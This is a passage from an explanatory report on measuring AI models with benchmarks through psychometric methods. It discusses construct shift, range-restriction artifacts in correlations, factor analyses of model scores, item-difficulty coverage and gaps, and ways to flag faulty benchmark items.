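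Epoch AI already had a harder test, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). It contains 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed and that nobody had solved as of August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom picked them for their importance and difficulty. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 36 of 41 problems on the easier test and none of the 68 on this one, and neither test has many problems that it can solve about half the time.

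Checking proofs by computer makes a wrong answer key almost impossible, as long as the problem is translated correctly into Lean. But it also makes the task harder, because the model has to write its proof in Lean. An AI proof about one famous Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that Lean's library didn't contain. A model that found such a proof but couldn't translate it within the budget of $300 per problem would score the same as one that made no progress.

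## Can one benchmark measure different abilities in weak and strong test-takers?

A benchmark can have plenty of items at every level, all with correct answer keys, and still measure one ability in weak models and another in strong ones. In this situation, called construct shift, one ability causes most of the differences in score among weak test-takers, and a different ability causes most of the differences among strong ones.

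Suppose pupils must understand an arithmetic word problem and then do the calculation, and their chance of solving it is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second. A pupil who understands 30% of the questions and gets 90% of the calculations right would solve 27% of the problems. Improving this pupil's reading by ten percentage points would add 9 points to the score, while improving calculation by ten would add only 3. These gains are reversed for a pupil who understands 90% of the questions and gets 30% of the calculations right. The same problems would therefore mostly test reading in the first pupil and calculation in the second.

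These two pupils have the same score, so they don't show that the test measures different abilities in weak and strong pupils. It would if most weak pupils struggled to read the questions and nearly all strong pupils read them easily. Strachan, Cho and colleagues (2021) note that almost all students master low-level skills by the higher grades. A skill that everyone has can't explain why some people score higher than others. In *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025) analysed data from tests in which an assessor read the mathematics questions aloud to young children to reduce the effect of reading ability.

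A benchmark can measure different abilities in weak and strong test-takers even if each item measures the same ability in everyone. An item mainly separates test-takers whose ability is near its difficulty, so if the easy items are all arithmetic and the hard items are all proofs, score differences among weak models come almost entirely from arithmetic and those among strong models from proofs. Beginners and experts may also solve the same item by different processes, which is why Messick wanted researchers to compare their strategies.

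### Are abilities less closely linked in able people?

The most often cited human evidence comes from intelligence tests. In 1927, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that scores on different mental tests correlate more strongly among less able people than among more able ones. One explanation is that weak basic processes hold low scorers back on every task, while high scorers' abilities can vary more from task to task. If so, test scores reflect general ability more among low scorers and particular talents more among high scorers. *Do Cognitive–Achievement Relations Vary by General Ability Level?* similarly suggests that general ability may predict school achievement better among weaker pupils, and specific abilities better among stronger ones.

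*Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* describes a study of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren. Researchers split the children into high and low scorers on a verbal reasoning test, then measured how much of the variation in seven other tests a single common component explained. It explained 43.6% among the low scorers and 36.2% among the high scorers. Splitting the children by spatial or numerical ability instead gave gaps of 5 to 7 percentage points in the same direction.

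Reviews of the research mostly support Spearman. Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, combined 408 studies from a century of research and found that the average correlation between tests falls as ability rises. *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022) reviewed 51 studies with 264,300 participants and found that most supported the hypothesis, in both children and adults. *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* (2025) reported the effect at all ages among 4,129 Germans who took the Wechsler intelligence tests.

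This pattern doesn't always appear. In *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, Arden and Plomin (2007) tested British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10. The common component explained more of the variation in scores among the less able children at every age, but the difference was mostly too small to be statistically significant.

Spearman's hypothesis is about how tests relate to each other, so it doesn't imply construct shift even if it is right. A mathematics test could measure the same mathematical ability in everyone, even if that ability were less closely tied to vocabulary among stronger test-takers. We would expect correlations to fall if tests measured different things at different levels, but they can fall for other reasons too.

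### From whole numbers to fractions

School tests provide more direct evidence because their content visibly changes between grades. To follow pupils from year to year, testing companies put the tests for different grades on one scale, usually by including some of the same questions in neighbouring grades. The National Research Council's *Getting Value Out of Value-Added* (2010) describes California's standards, which emphasized whole numbers and simple fractions in fourth grade and extended arithmetic to fractions, decimals and negative numbers in fifth. A fifth-grader's answer to a question on complex fractions might reflect what they have learned, while a fourth-grader's might be a guess.

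Martineau (2006), in *Distorting Value Added*, showed mathematically that such scales can badly distort estimates of teachers' contributions to their pupils' progress. Suppose a fifth-grade test gives 80% of its marks for fractions and 20% for whole numbers. One teacher has a class that is behind and raises its whole-number results by ten points. Another raises a class's fraction results by ten points. The first class's test score rises by 2 points and the second's by 8, even though both teachers improved results in what they taught by the same amount. Martineau found that effective teachers can look ineffective because their pupils are outside the range that the grade's test measures well.

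The results of a mathematics test can depend on which part of mathematics it emphasizes. The National Research Council describes a study that estimated the effects of the same teachers twice, once from the procedures part of a mathematics test and once from the problem-solving part. The correlations between the two sets of estimates were generally low.

Ignoring a shift also makes a test look better than it is. In the simulations in *Exploring the Full-information Bifactor Model in Vertical Scaling with Construct Shift*, a statistical model that assumed a single ability overestimated how well items distinguish stronger from weaker test-takers, and it estimated people's ability less accurately as the shift grew. Evaluators who ignore a shift could therefore report a smaller standard error even though their measurements are less accurate.

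Experts at the Council's workshop disagreed about how serious this is in practice. Grade levels are also an imperfect stand-in for levels of ability, because the fifth-grade test has different questions from the fourth-grade one. A benchmark gives every model the same questions, but the ones that separate weak models from each other can differ from the ones that separate strong models.

### Why a lower correlation proves so little

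The main objection to the evidence from correlations is that they shrink whenever researchers narrow the range of ability, even if nothing else changes. Imagine two tests that both depend on one general ability. Each score is that ability plus something unrelated, such as luck or a knack for that particular test. In the whole population, general ability has a variance of 1 and the unrelated part has a variance of 0.5. If V is the variance of ability in a group, the correlation between the tests is

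correlation = V / (V + 0.5)

The table shows what happens when ability follows a bell curve and researchers select people by their ability.

| Group | Variance of ability | Correlation between the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Bottom half | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Top half | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Bottom 90% | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Top 10% | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The tests measure the same thing in every row. Yet a researcher who compared the top 10% with everyone else would find a correlation of 0.25 in the top group and 0.59 in the rest, and could easily conclude that different abilities are less closely related in able people. Comparing the top half with the bottom half avoids this mistake here, but only because the bell curve is symmetrical.

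Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues (2021), in *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, simulated 17,000 people with scores on two pairs of tests, then kept only the 12,218 whose general score was below a cutoff. The correlations between tests from different pairs fell from about 0.57 to 0.33. Spearman's hypothesis would predict a rise, because the remaining group was less able.

A lack of difficult items can have the same effect. The 100-item benchmark used earlier to explain precision was much less reliable in a strong group than in a weaker one with the same spread of ability. Two benchmarks built to that plan would therefore correlate at only 0.35 in the stronger group and 0.85 in the weaker one, even though they measure the same thing in both groups.

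Korneev and colleagues also simulated a test with more easy tasks than hard ones, and compared the results with simulated data in which Spearman's effect was real. They couldn't clearly distinguish the two using a widely used modern method. They consider the effect so weak that only very large samples can confirm it, so small quirks of a test's scale matter. *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence*, however, describes the effect as large enough to matter in practice.

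*Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance* (Sorjonen and Melin, 2020) also simulated test-takers, and gave some of them a handicap such as illness, low motivation or confusion about the language. Those with a large handicap did badly on everything, which made the tests correlate more closely among low scorers. This pattern would mislead an intelligence researcher, since it comes from the handicap and not from intelligence. But someone evaluating AI models may want to look for it, because a model that can't follow the answer format also does badly on everything, and its scores reflect something other than the ability being tested.

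### Compare slopes, and match on ability

In the two-test example, the correlation varies from group to group, but the slope is the same in every row of the table. One more unit of ability always adds one point to each test's expected score. Researchers who want to know whether a test measures the same thing in two groups should therefore compare slopes instead of correlations.

When psychometricians test for measurement invariance, they check, among other things, whether a test measures the same ability in different groups. A test is invariant if people with equal ability have the same chance of each result, whichever group they belong to. Researchers usually check first whether the same items cluster together in both groups, then whether scores rise equally fast with ability, and then whether people of equal ability get equal scores on average. At each step, they require the relevant model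 parameters to be equal across groups and see whether the model fits noticeably worse.

In *Validation of longitudinal achievement constructs of vertically scaled computerised adaptive tests*, Wang, Jiao and Zhang (2013) followed large samples of pupils in ten American states through five rounds of reading and mathematics testing, from the end of grade 5 to the end of grade 7. They tested for invariance and concluded that each test measured the same thing throughout. This is evidence against a rapid shift in what the tests measure from one grade to the next.

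The study is weaker evidence about ability levels because it compared the same pupils at different times, and pupils' abilities change much less over two years of school than abilities differ between a weak and a strong AI model. The tests also chose questions to suit each pupil, so Wang and colleagues had to analyse scores for whole topics, which could hide changes in individual items. Wang worked for the organization that publishes the tests, though the other two authors did not.

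Researchers can check single items for differential item functioning by matching people from two groups on ability and comparing their success on each item. If boys and girls with equal mathematical ability do equally well on most questions but not on one about baseball, the baseball question probably measures something besides mathematics.

Researchers can't apply this method directly to weak and strong test-takers, because the two groups can't be matched on ability. They can instead compare people of equal ability who differ in something else, such as reading, and repeat the comparison at each ability level. Suppose pupils take a calculation test with no words in it, then a set of word problems. Among pupils who are weak at calculation, good readers solve 45% of the word problems and poor readers solve 25%. Among those who are strong at calculation, good readers solve 75% and poor readers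 73%. In this example, reading affects the scores of weak pupils far more than those of strong ones.

The researchers need the separate calculation test because matching pupils by their total score on the word problems would pair poor readers who calculate well with good readers who calculate badly. No item would then seem biased, because every item puts poor readers at the same disadvantage.

### What thousands of open models have in common

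Researchers studying AI benchmarks have mostly asked how many abilities explain the scores of all models together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analyzes the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language problems. Models that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.64 between tasks. A single factor (a statistical summary of what the tasks have in common) accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks share.

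Kearns suspected that this factor mainly reflected model size. The number of parameters explained 47.4% of the variation in the factor. After Kearns removed the effect of size from every task, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

Narrowing the range could explain all of that fall, so it need not count against a general ability. Assume that one ability produces the whole correlation of 0.64, leaving 0.36 of each task's variation unrelated. If size explains 47.4% of the ability, removing size reduces the shared variation from 0.64 to 0.337. The new correlation would be 0.337 / (0.337 + 0.36), or 0.48. This crude calculation treats all 19 tasks as alike, so the exact match is partly luck. Still, it shows that we would expect this result if bigger models simply have more of one ability.

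Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, which in turn influence the scores. The dominant factor disappeared, and three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns concludes that including size exposed the general factor as an illusion. However, Kearns also converted the scores in this analysis to a scale that stretches out differences near chance and near 100%. With the new scale but without size, the split was nearly the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. So the change of scale seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference. The number of abilities a benchmark appears to measure can depend on how researchers treat scores near the floor and ceiling.

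The three factors weakly suggest construct shift. The first begins to rise in fairly small models and is strongest on tasks such as counting objects and reading a table. The second rises later, on tasks such as recognizing sarcasm and judging causes. The third appears mostly in the largest models and is strongest on tasks that require keeping track of changes over many steps. If this is right, differences in total score among small models mostly reflect simple counting and reading, while differences among large models reflect more of the second and third factors.

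Difficulty alone could produce a similar pattern. Small models guess on all the hardest tasks and large models begin to solve them, so scores on those tasks rise together and can look like a separate ability. The stretched scale should reduce this problem, but it can't recover differences between models that are all guessing.

Kearns came closest to using prediction to compare ability levels. For each of 19 tasks, Kearns estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, learned how those abilities related to the bottom 80% of scores on the omitted task, and used that relationship to predict the top 20%. If the abilities that matter change near the top, these predictions should be less accurate. The average squared error was higher in the top group (1.16) than in the bottom group (0.86), but a few tasks accounted for the increase. On 13 of the 19 tasks, the error was smaller in the top group.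 On Web of Lies, which has logic puzzles about who is telling the truth, the error was 4.84 in the top group and 0.48 in the bottom group.

These results are too mixed to be evidence for or against a shift. Web of Lies has only two answer options, so many of the weaker models may have been guessing, in which case there would be little to learn from their scores. The groups were also chosen using the same scores that the method has to predict, which makes it hard to compare prediction errors between groups.

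### One test says one ability, another says several

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether economic benchmarks, which test paid professional work and practical tasks, measure anything that academic benchmarks don't. The data came from a public leaderboard in July 2026, where 421 configurations had enough scores to include. A configuration is one model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. The main analysis used the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, four of which were economic.

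Zhu ran two tests, fixing the hypotheses and thresholds in advance. In the structural test, Zhu checked whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own after allowing for the models' release dates. They didn't, and by the usual rule, only one factor was worth keeping.

The predictive test used eleven benchmarks to predict scores on the twelfth, repeating this for each economic benchmark. A plain average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation. Using three factors raised this to 81% and reduced the squared error by 0.037 on a standardized scale (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), so the benchmarks contain some information that a single average misses. Predictions for the eight academic benchmarks improved at least as much, so the result isn't evidence of a specifically economic ability.

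The two tests can disagree because they differ in sensitivity. With 96 configurations, the structural test can distinguish a second factor from chance only if the factor is fairly large, while a small improvement in prediction may be detectable. The predictive result is weakened by the fact that it held for methods that fit straight lines but reversed for methods based on decision trees. Trees can follow a curve, such as the flattening of scores near a ceiling, so the extra factors may partly have been compensating for the straight lines' inability to do so. This explanation is uncertain because the trees also predicted worse overall.

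Zhu also found that the dominant factor follows something other than the benchmarks' subjects. Release date explained about half of it. Adjusting for date lowered the factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty range included no change. Zhu points out that newer models really are better, so adjusting for date also removes real progress. The same caution applies to adjusting for size.

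Kearns and Zhu each analyze all the models together rather than comparing weak and strong models directly. This can show that several abilities affect the scores, but not that their importance changes between levels. Finding a single dominant factor doesn't rule out such a change, because almost any set of benchmarks will correlate highly across a wide mixture of weak and strong models.

### A study that would answer the question

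A direct study needs models from many developers at several levels of ability, with a similar spread of ability in each group. It should group them using a separate benchmark, so that the scores being studied don't determine which models count as weak. It should also avoid near-copies. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) notes that many entries on the leaderboard Kearns used are modified versions of a few base models. A thousand entries can therefore provide much less evidence than a thousand independent models.

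The study would also need separate measures of the skills that might be involved, and the names of existing benchmarks are a poor guide to finding them. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Benchmarks of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often ranked the models as similarly as benchmarks of the same capability did. Rankings on one measure of social bias, BBQ-accuracy, agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A researcher who wants to show that scores shift from measuring reading to measuring calculation must first find a reading test and a calculation test that rank the models differently.

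The most informative experiment would present each mathematics problem in two versions, a short sentence and a page of prose, with the same calculation in both. Researchers would give weaker models easier calculations, so that each group solves about half of the short versions and has equal room to do worse. If the long versions lower the weak models' score from 50% to 30% and the strong models' from 50% to 48%, reading matters much more at the lower level. If both groups fall to 40%, reading affects the scores, but there is no sign that it matters more at one level than the other.

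The researchers should also give some identical problems to neighbouring groups. Few problems are easy enough for very weak models to sometimes solve and hard enough for very strong models to sometimes fail, so a chain of smaller comparisons would work better. Martineau similarly recommended testing pupils in adjacent grades on the upper grade's content. For each pair of groups, the researchers could then check whether success rises equally fast with calculation skill and with reading skill.

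Researchers could use existing data to do the part that needs no new problems. The leaderboard Kearns used has results on five other benchmarks, so they could sort the models by MMLU-Pro score and compare the slopes on BIG-Bench Hard in the weaker and stronger groups. But the leaderboard stopped accepting models in March 2025, so even its strongest entries are far behind the models that now reach the ceiling of most benchmarks.

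## How can you find the levels that a benchmark covers badly?

An evaluator needs the text of the items and a table showing which models passed which ones. The search then takes five steps:

1. State the range of ability that the benchmark has to cover, and how precise it has to be there.
2. Place the models and the items on one scale and look for levels without items.
3. Calculate the information at each level of the range.
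4. Inspect items that behave strangely, such as those that stronger models fail more often.
5. Check the content of the items against a description of what each level should demand.

### State the range before looking at the items

Measurement range depends on how the benchmark will be used, so the evaluator should start by specifying the use. Suppose a developer wants to notice when further training raises a model's ability by one unit. For that gain to be at least twice its standard error, the ability estimates before and after training each need a standard error of no more than 0.35, which requires information of at least 8. The 100-item benchmark used earlier to explain precision provides that much from just above θ = −3 to just below θ = 2. To notice gains of half a unit, the developer needs information of at least 32. The benchmark's information never exceeds 23, so it has no measurement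 range for this use.

The ability scale has no natural zero, so it helps to mark the ends of the range with models or tasks. For example, the developer might choose the range from the current model's ability to the level at which a model solves half of all regional-contest problems.

### Put models and items on one map

A Wright map, named after the psychometrician Benjamin Wright, shows test-takers on one side of a scale and items on the other. Item response theory makes this possible because, as Arkoudas and Batzoglou note, it places models and items on a shared scale. The table below is a rough Wright map of the invented mathematics benchmark, which has 50 easy problems, 45 hard ones and five olympiad problems. It assumes that every item has a discrimination of 1 and that problems of the same kind are equally difficult.

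| Position on the scale | Models | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown, but high | | 5 olympiad problems |
| Above 3 | Strong model | |
| 1 to 3 | | |
| About 0 | Middling model | 45 hard school problems |
| −3 to −1 | | |
| −3.4 | | 50 easy school problems |
| −4 | Weak model | |

The map shows the empty stretch above the hard school problems, which you couldn't see from the strong model's score of 95. The map can't place the strong model exactly, because a model that solves all 45 hard problems could be anywhere above about 3.

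The weak model has trouble with formatting, so the scorer marked 25 of its correct answers wrong. This puts the model at −4 on the map. Counting those answers would move it to about −2.2, but nothing on the map indicates that it is misplaced.

Distances on the map are easiest to read when all items discriminate equally. A model one unit above an item passes it 73% of the time if the item's discrimination (a) is 1, but 62% of the time if a = 0.5 and 88% if a = 2. If discrimination varies a lot, the evaluator should mark the weakly discriminating items, since a cluster of them can make a level look better covered than it is.

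### How evenly do the items spread?

Sun and colleagues summarize the item side of such a map in two numbers. They treat a benchmark as a distribution over difficulty, where each of the n items has weight 1/n at its own difficulty. A model's score is then the weighted average of its success rates at those difficulties.

The first number, the mismatch, is the average distance that the items would have to move to match a target distribution. If the target is an even spread from 0 to 1, the evaluator sorts the difficulties z from easiest to hardest and calculates

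mismatch = (1/n) × Σ |zᵢ − (i − ½)/n|

Five items might be at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1, while an even spread would put them at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The distances between the actual and even positions are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. Their average, 0.22, is the mismatch.

Sun and colleagues prove that mismatch limits how far a benchmark can misrepresent the gap between two models. If one model's lead over the other changes by at most L for each unit of difficulty, its lead on the benchmark differs from its lead on the target distribution by at most L × mismatch. For MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with a mismatch of 0.164, an L of 0.5 would allow a distortion of up to about 8 percentage points. A model that leads by more than that on the target distribution can't fall behind on the benchmark. Running the benchmark more times reduces the effect of luck but not this distortion.

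The evaluator can choose any target. A test of whether models have reached one threshold should have most of its items near that threshold, so there would be a good reason for its high mismatch with an even spread. Sun and colleagues recommend the even spread only for people who have no idea where on the scale two models will differ. They prove that the even spread is then the only target that preserves the models' average difference in the worst case. However, the proof assumes that equal lengths of the difficulty scale matter equally, which is much of what one would want it to justify. Stretching the upper half of the scale would change which set of items counts as evenly spread.

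### What can hide in the widest gap

The second number is the widest gap in difficulty between neighbouring items. Suppose a developer tests a model before and after more training, using a statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate. The training has raised the model's success rate by at least 20 points, but perhaps only within one stretch of the difficulty scale.

If that stretch is no wider than the widest gap, the whole improvement could lie inside the gap. The model would then be just as likely as before to pass each item, so its results would differ only by luck. The test would show an improvement 5% of the time, the same rate as if the training had done nothing. More runs wouldn't change that, because every run uses the same items.

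A stretch wider than the widest gap must contain at least one item, and enough attempts at that item will reveal the improvement. For the 30 problems in AIME24, the proof by Sun and colleagues guarantees that their test will detect the improvement 99% of the time only after about 1,100 attempts at each problem, though a more efficient test might need fewer.

The theorem is correct, but it describes a worst case that conflicts with how Sun and colleagues estimate difficulty. They use the one-parameter model, which gives every item the same discrimination. In that model, any rise in ability makes success more likely on every item, even if the rise falls within a gap between item difficulties. If AIME24's difficulties span six units, its widest gap, at 0.179 of the scale, is about 1.1 units wide. An AI model in the middle of that gap is about half a unit from the nearest items, which still provide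 93% of their maximum information.

The gap reduces precision only slightly if the one-parameter model is right, but it could hide progress if training teaches a model one technique that only certain problems require. It remains unclear how often this happens, because Sun and colleagues support their theorem with a survey of gaps rather than with a training run whose progress went undetected.

### Twenty-five benchmarks on the difficulty scale

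For 21 of the 25 benchmarks in the survey, Sun and colleagues ran 12 open models with between 1.7 billion and 397 billion parameters. They split the candidates into ten tiers by their rank on a public leaderboard, took one model from each tier, and added one more from the top and one from the bottom. Each model attempted each item between four and 32 times. For the other four benchmarks, which test agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), they used published results from 15 to 66 models.

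| Benchmark | Items | Mismatch with an even spread | Widest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
| AMC23 | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.080 | 0.066 |
| ZebraLogic | 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.027 |
| AIME24 | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 |

Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a mismatch of 0.10 or more, and eight had a gap of 0.10 or more. Only HumanEval was in both groups, so an evaluator who checked only one of the two numbers would miss most of the benchmarks with a high value on the other. The benchmarks with wide gaps are mostly small, while those with a high mismatch have between 164 and 4,241 items.

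The counts depend on the cutoff. A set of logic puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, with a gap of 0.099, fell just outside the first group. The widest gaps are also uncertain, with standard deviations between 0.017 and 0.041, so AIME26's true gap may be below 0.10, although it was measured at 0.119.

A gap wider than chance would produce isn't necessarily a practical problem. ScienceQA's widest gap is 18.8 times the width expected if the same number of items were scattered at random, but it covers less than a twentieth of the scale, and few developers need finer coverage than that.

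### Rescaling hides what lies beyond the hardest item

Before calculating either number, Sun and colleagues rescale the difficulties within each benchmark so that its easiest item is at 0 and its hardest is at 1. Their definition of the widest gap includes any space below the easiest item and above the hardest, but after rescaling that space is always zero.

The two numbers therefore can't show whether a benchmark is too easy or too hard for the models of interest. A benchmark with difficulties evenly spread from −3 to 0 and one with difficulties evenly spread from 0 to 3 would both get near-perfect results, although the first has no items near the level of a model at θ = 3. A gap of 0.1 in one benchmark also isn't necessarily as wide as a gap of 0.1 in another. A single extremely hard item, or one with a wrong answer key that no model matches, can stretch a benchmark's scale and make the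 gaps among its other items look narrower.

The evaluator can avoid this by measuring gaps on the original scale, with the ends of the target range as end points. The 100-item benchmark has items at −1, 0 and 1. After rescaling, the widest gaps are the two between these positions, and each covers half the scale. But if the developer needs to cover abilities from −3 to 3, the widest gaps are from −3 to −1 and from 1 to 3. Each takes up a third of the target range, twice as much as either gap between the items.

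### Calculate information across the range

The evaluator should also use the formulas given earlier to calculate information at regular steps across the target range. Where information falls below the required value, the map shows whether items are missing or uninformative.

*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks in this way. It used results from eight of the stronger models of the time, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5, and four weaker ones. Its method, PSN-IRT, trains two neural networks together. One estimates each model's ability, and the other estimates each item's difficulty, discrimination, guessing rate and upper limit on success. Training adjusts these estimates to make the four-parameter formula predict as accurately as possible which models pass which items.

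Zhou, Huang and colleagues found that even the harder benchmarks had many items with difficulties well below the abilities of the best models. Some items had a difficulty of about 1, while the best models had abilities above 3. With a discrimination of 1 and no slips, a model with an ability of 3 passes such an item 88% of the time. They also measured headroom, which is the slope of an item's curve at the ability of the best model. GPQA Diamond had the most headroom on average and GSM8K had the least. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the headroom has probably shrunk further.

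No benchmark did well on every measure. Chinese SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, ranked first overall but ninth of 11 for the upper limit on success. A low limit can mean that a question is too vague for even an excellent model to answer reliably.

An experiment in the same study shows why evaluators should look at information at the levels they care about, not just at discrimination. Zhou, Huang and colleagues picked the 1,000 most discriminating items. These items separated strong models from weak ones very sharply, but the strong models all got practically the same score on them.

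The 1,000 most informative items, by contrast, ranked the strong models almost as human voters do on two public leaderboards. Their rank correlation with the voters' ranking was 0.90, compared with 0.24 for all the items together. These values are consistent with a comparison of seven models, which form 21 pairs. In that case, the informative items would have put 20 pairs in the voters' order, and the whole collection 13. The difference is large, but it comes from very few models, and the researchers used results from the same models to choose the items.

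### Inspect items that stronger models answer worse

Information calculations assume that success becomes more likely as ability rises. An item that violates this assumption may have a wrong answer key, or it may measure something different from the rest of the benchmark.

BSDProbe, the method that Hu and colleagues used to find flat items, can also find these. It ranks six models by overall performance and fits each item's success rates over 20 attempts with a curve that can't slope downward. It flags an item if there is at most a 5% chance that luck alone would produce such a large gap between the observed success rates and the curve.

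The researchers repeated this with three sets of models: six from the Qwen3 family, six from the older Qwen2.5 family, and a mixture from several developers.

| Benchmark | Flagged with Qwen3 | Flagged with Qwen2.5 | Flagged with mixed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56% | 48% | 58% |
| MMLU | 32% | 27% | 31% |
| TriviaQA | 25% | 26% | 37% |
| PopQA | 20% | 20% | 27% |
| GSM8K | 9% | 4% | 28% |
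| MATH | 8% | 4% | 7% |

The figures for MATH are close to the false-alarm rate of 5%, so most of its flagged items may be fine. The result for GSM8K depends heavily on which models are used. On the same questions, the share of flagged items is 4% with Qwen2.5 and 28% with the mixed set. Models from one family share much of their training and tend to get better at the same things as they grow. In a mixed set, a model that is weaker overall may simply be better at certain kinds of problem.

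GPQA has the highest rate with every set. This is better evidence that GPQA measures these particular models badly than that it is a bad benchmark for experts or stronger models, and it doesn't show that half of the questions are faulty. The questions are very hard for models of this size, and better models can choose the tempting wrong options more often than worse models that only guess. BSDProbe also treats the ranking of the models as known, although the ranking is less certain on a benchmark where they score close together.

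A person still needs to read the flagged items. Hu and colleagues read theirs and found duplicate answer options, wrong reference answers and a question that didn't make clear whom it was about. The flagged MATH item they describe was fine in the original benchmark, but their program had extracted its answer incorrectly.

BSDProbe doesn't detect one important fault, a wrong answer key that no model ever matches. The success rate is then zero for every model, and a flat line doesn't break the rule.

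Evaluators who have results from many models but can't run repeated attempts can instead compare items with one another. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) calculates, for each pair of items, how much of the variation in success on one can be explained by a rising function of success on the other. The result counts as negative if models that pass one item tend to fail the other. Human reviewers then start with the items whose average over all their pairings is lowest. The method is meant to find wrong keys, faulty grading, ambiguous wording and items that test something outside the construct, but it can't tell these causes apart.

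This average can be misleading for very hard or very easy items. Suppose the best 2 of 100 models pass a very hard item and the best 50 pass a middling one. The two results are fully consistent about which models are better, yet each item explains only 2% of the variation in the other. If the best 40 models passed the first item, the figure would be 67%. A sound item can therefore end up near the front of the queue just because of its difficulty. Comparing each item only with others of similar difficulty would reduce this problem.

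### Check what each level demands

Even if every item has good statistics, the hard ones may be hard for reasons unrelated to the ability being measured. To check, the evaluator needs to compare the items' content with an account of what harder work in the field involves. Messick wanted test makers to start with this comparison.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides 18 rubrics for this purpose. Each rubric describes one kind of demand at levels from 0, for none, to "5+", and gives three example tasks for each level. Eleven rubrics cover abilities such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a task is and how much material it contains. A separate scale from 0 to 100 records how hard it is to get the answer by guessing.

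One of their examples is a classic test of whether someone understands that another person can hold a false belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The person taking the test has to say where Sally will look. This task might be at level 4 for understanding other minds but at level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The rubric for volume covers a common way of making benchmarks harder, which is to add more work to each item. If an item has ten simple additions and all ten must be right, models will fail it more often than a single addition, but the longer item requires no better understanding of arithmetic. Rewriting the earlier triangle problem with old units in a page of legal prose should raise its level for volume and leave its level for quantitative reasoning about the same. Asking for a proof should raise its level for quantitative reasoning.

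Applying 18 rubrics by hand to a large benchmark would take too long, so a language model does the rating. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues checked its ratings against people's and found good agreement. They then used it to rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks, which gave 289,944 ratings.

An evaluator can count how many items a benchmark has at each level of the ability it is meant to measure. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues call a benchmark sensitive if it has enough items at every level, and specific if its items require no other abilities. Many of the benchmarks they examined lacked one or both qualities.

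An evaluator who suspects a construct shift will find it most useful to compare the demands of the easy and hard items. If quantitative reasoning stays at level 2 from the easiest items to the hardest while volume rises from 1 to 4, the benchmark probably separates weak models by their mathematical ability and strong ones by their ability to work through a lot of material without a mistake.

The ratings describe tasks in human terms, but a task that is demanding for a person may be easy for a model, or the reverse. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tested this by using the ratings to predict which items 15 language models would pass. The predictions were better than those of other methods, especially on tasks and benchmarks that the predictor hadn't seen. The ratings therefore capture much of what makes tasks hard for models as well as people. Individual ratings may still be wrong, however,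 and they don't show whether an item's answer key is correct.

### How far can you trust estimates from a dozen models?

All of these methods except the demand ratings depend on which models took the test. They use models' results to estimate the properties of items, much as a benchmark uses results on items to estimate models' abilities, but there are usually far fewer models than items.

Suppose 12 models have exactly known abilities, evenly spaced from −3 to 3, and every item has a discrimination of 1. If each model attempts an item once, the standard error of the item's estimated difficulty is about 0.77 for an item of difficulty 0, but about 1.9 for an item of difficulty 5, which is two units above the best model. An evaluator therefore can't be confident that a one-unit gap near the top of a map of item difficulties is real.

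With 32 attempts per model, the standard error for the item of difficulty 0 falls to 0.14. But the extra attempts only add information about the same 12 models. If three of them saw the problem during training, they will pass it every time, and the estimate will be wrong despite its small standard error. Hu and colleagues also found that the number of models mattered more than the number of attempts in BSDProbe. Using 15 attempts instead of 20 left an average of at least 90% of the decisions about which items to review unchanged, while using three models instead of six left between 66% and 95% unchanged.

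Discrimination is harder to estimate than difficulty. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested how well estimates of it replicate, using up to 192 models. The researchers split the models into two random halves, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, then re-estimated their discrimination in the other. The items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests that a model should refuse, and 38% on HarmBench, a similar benchmark.

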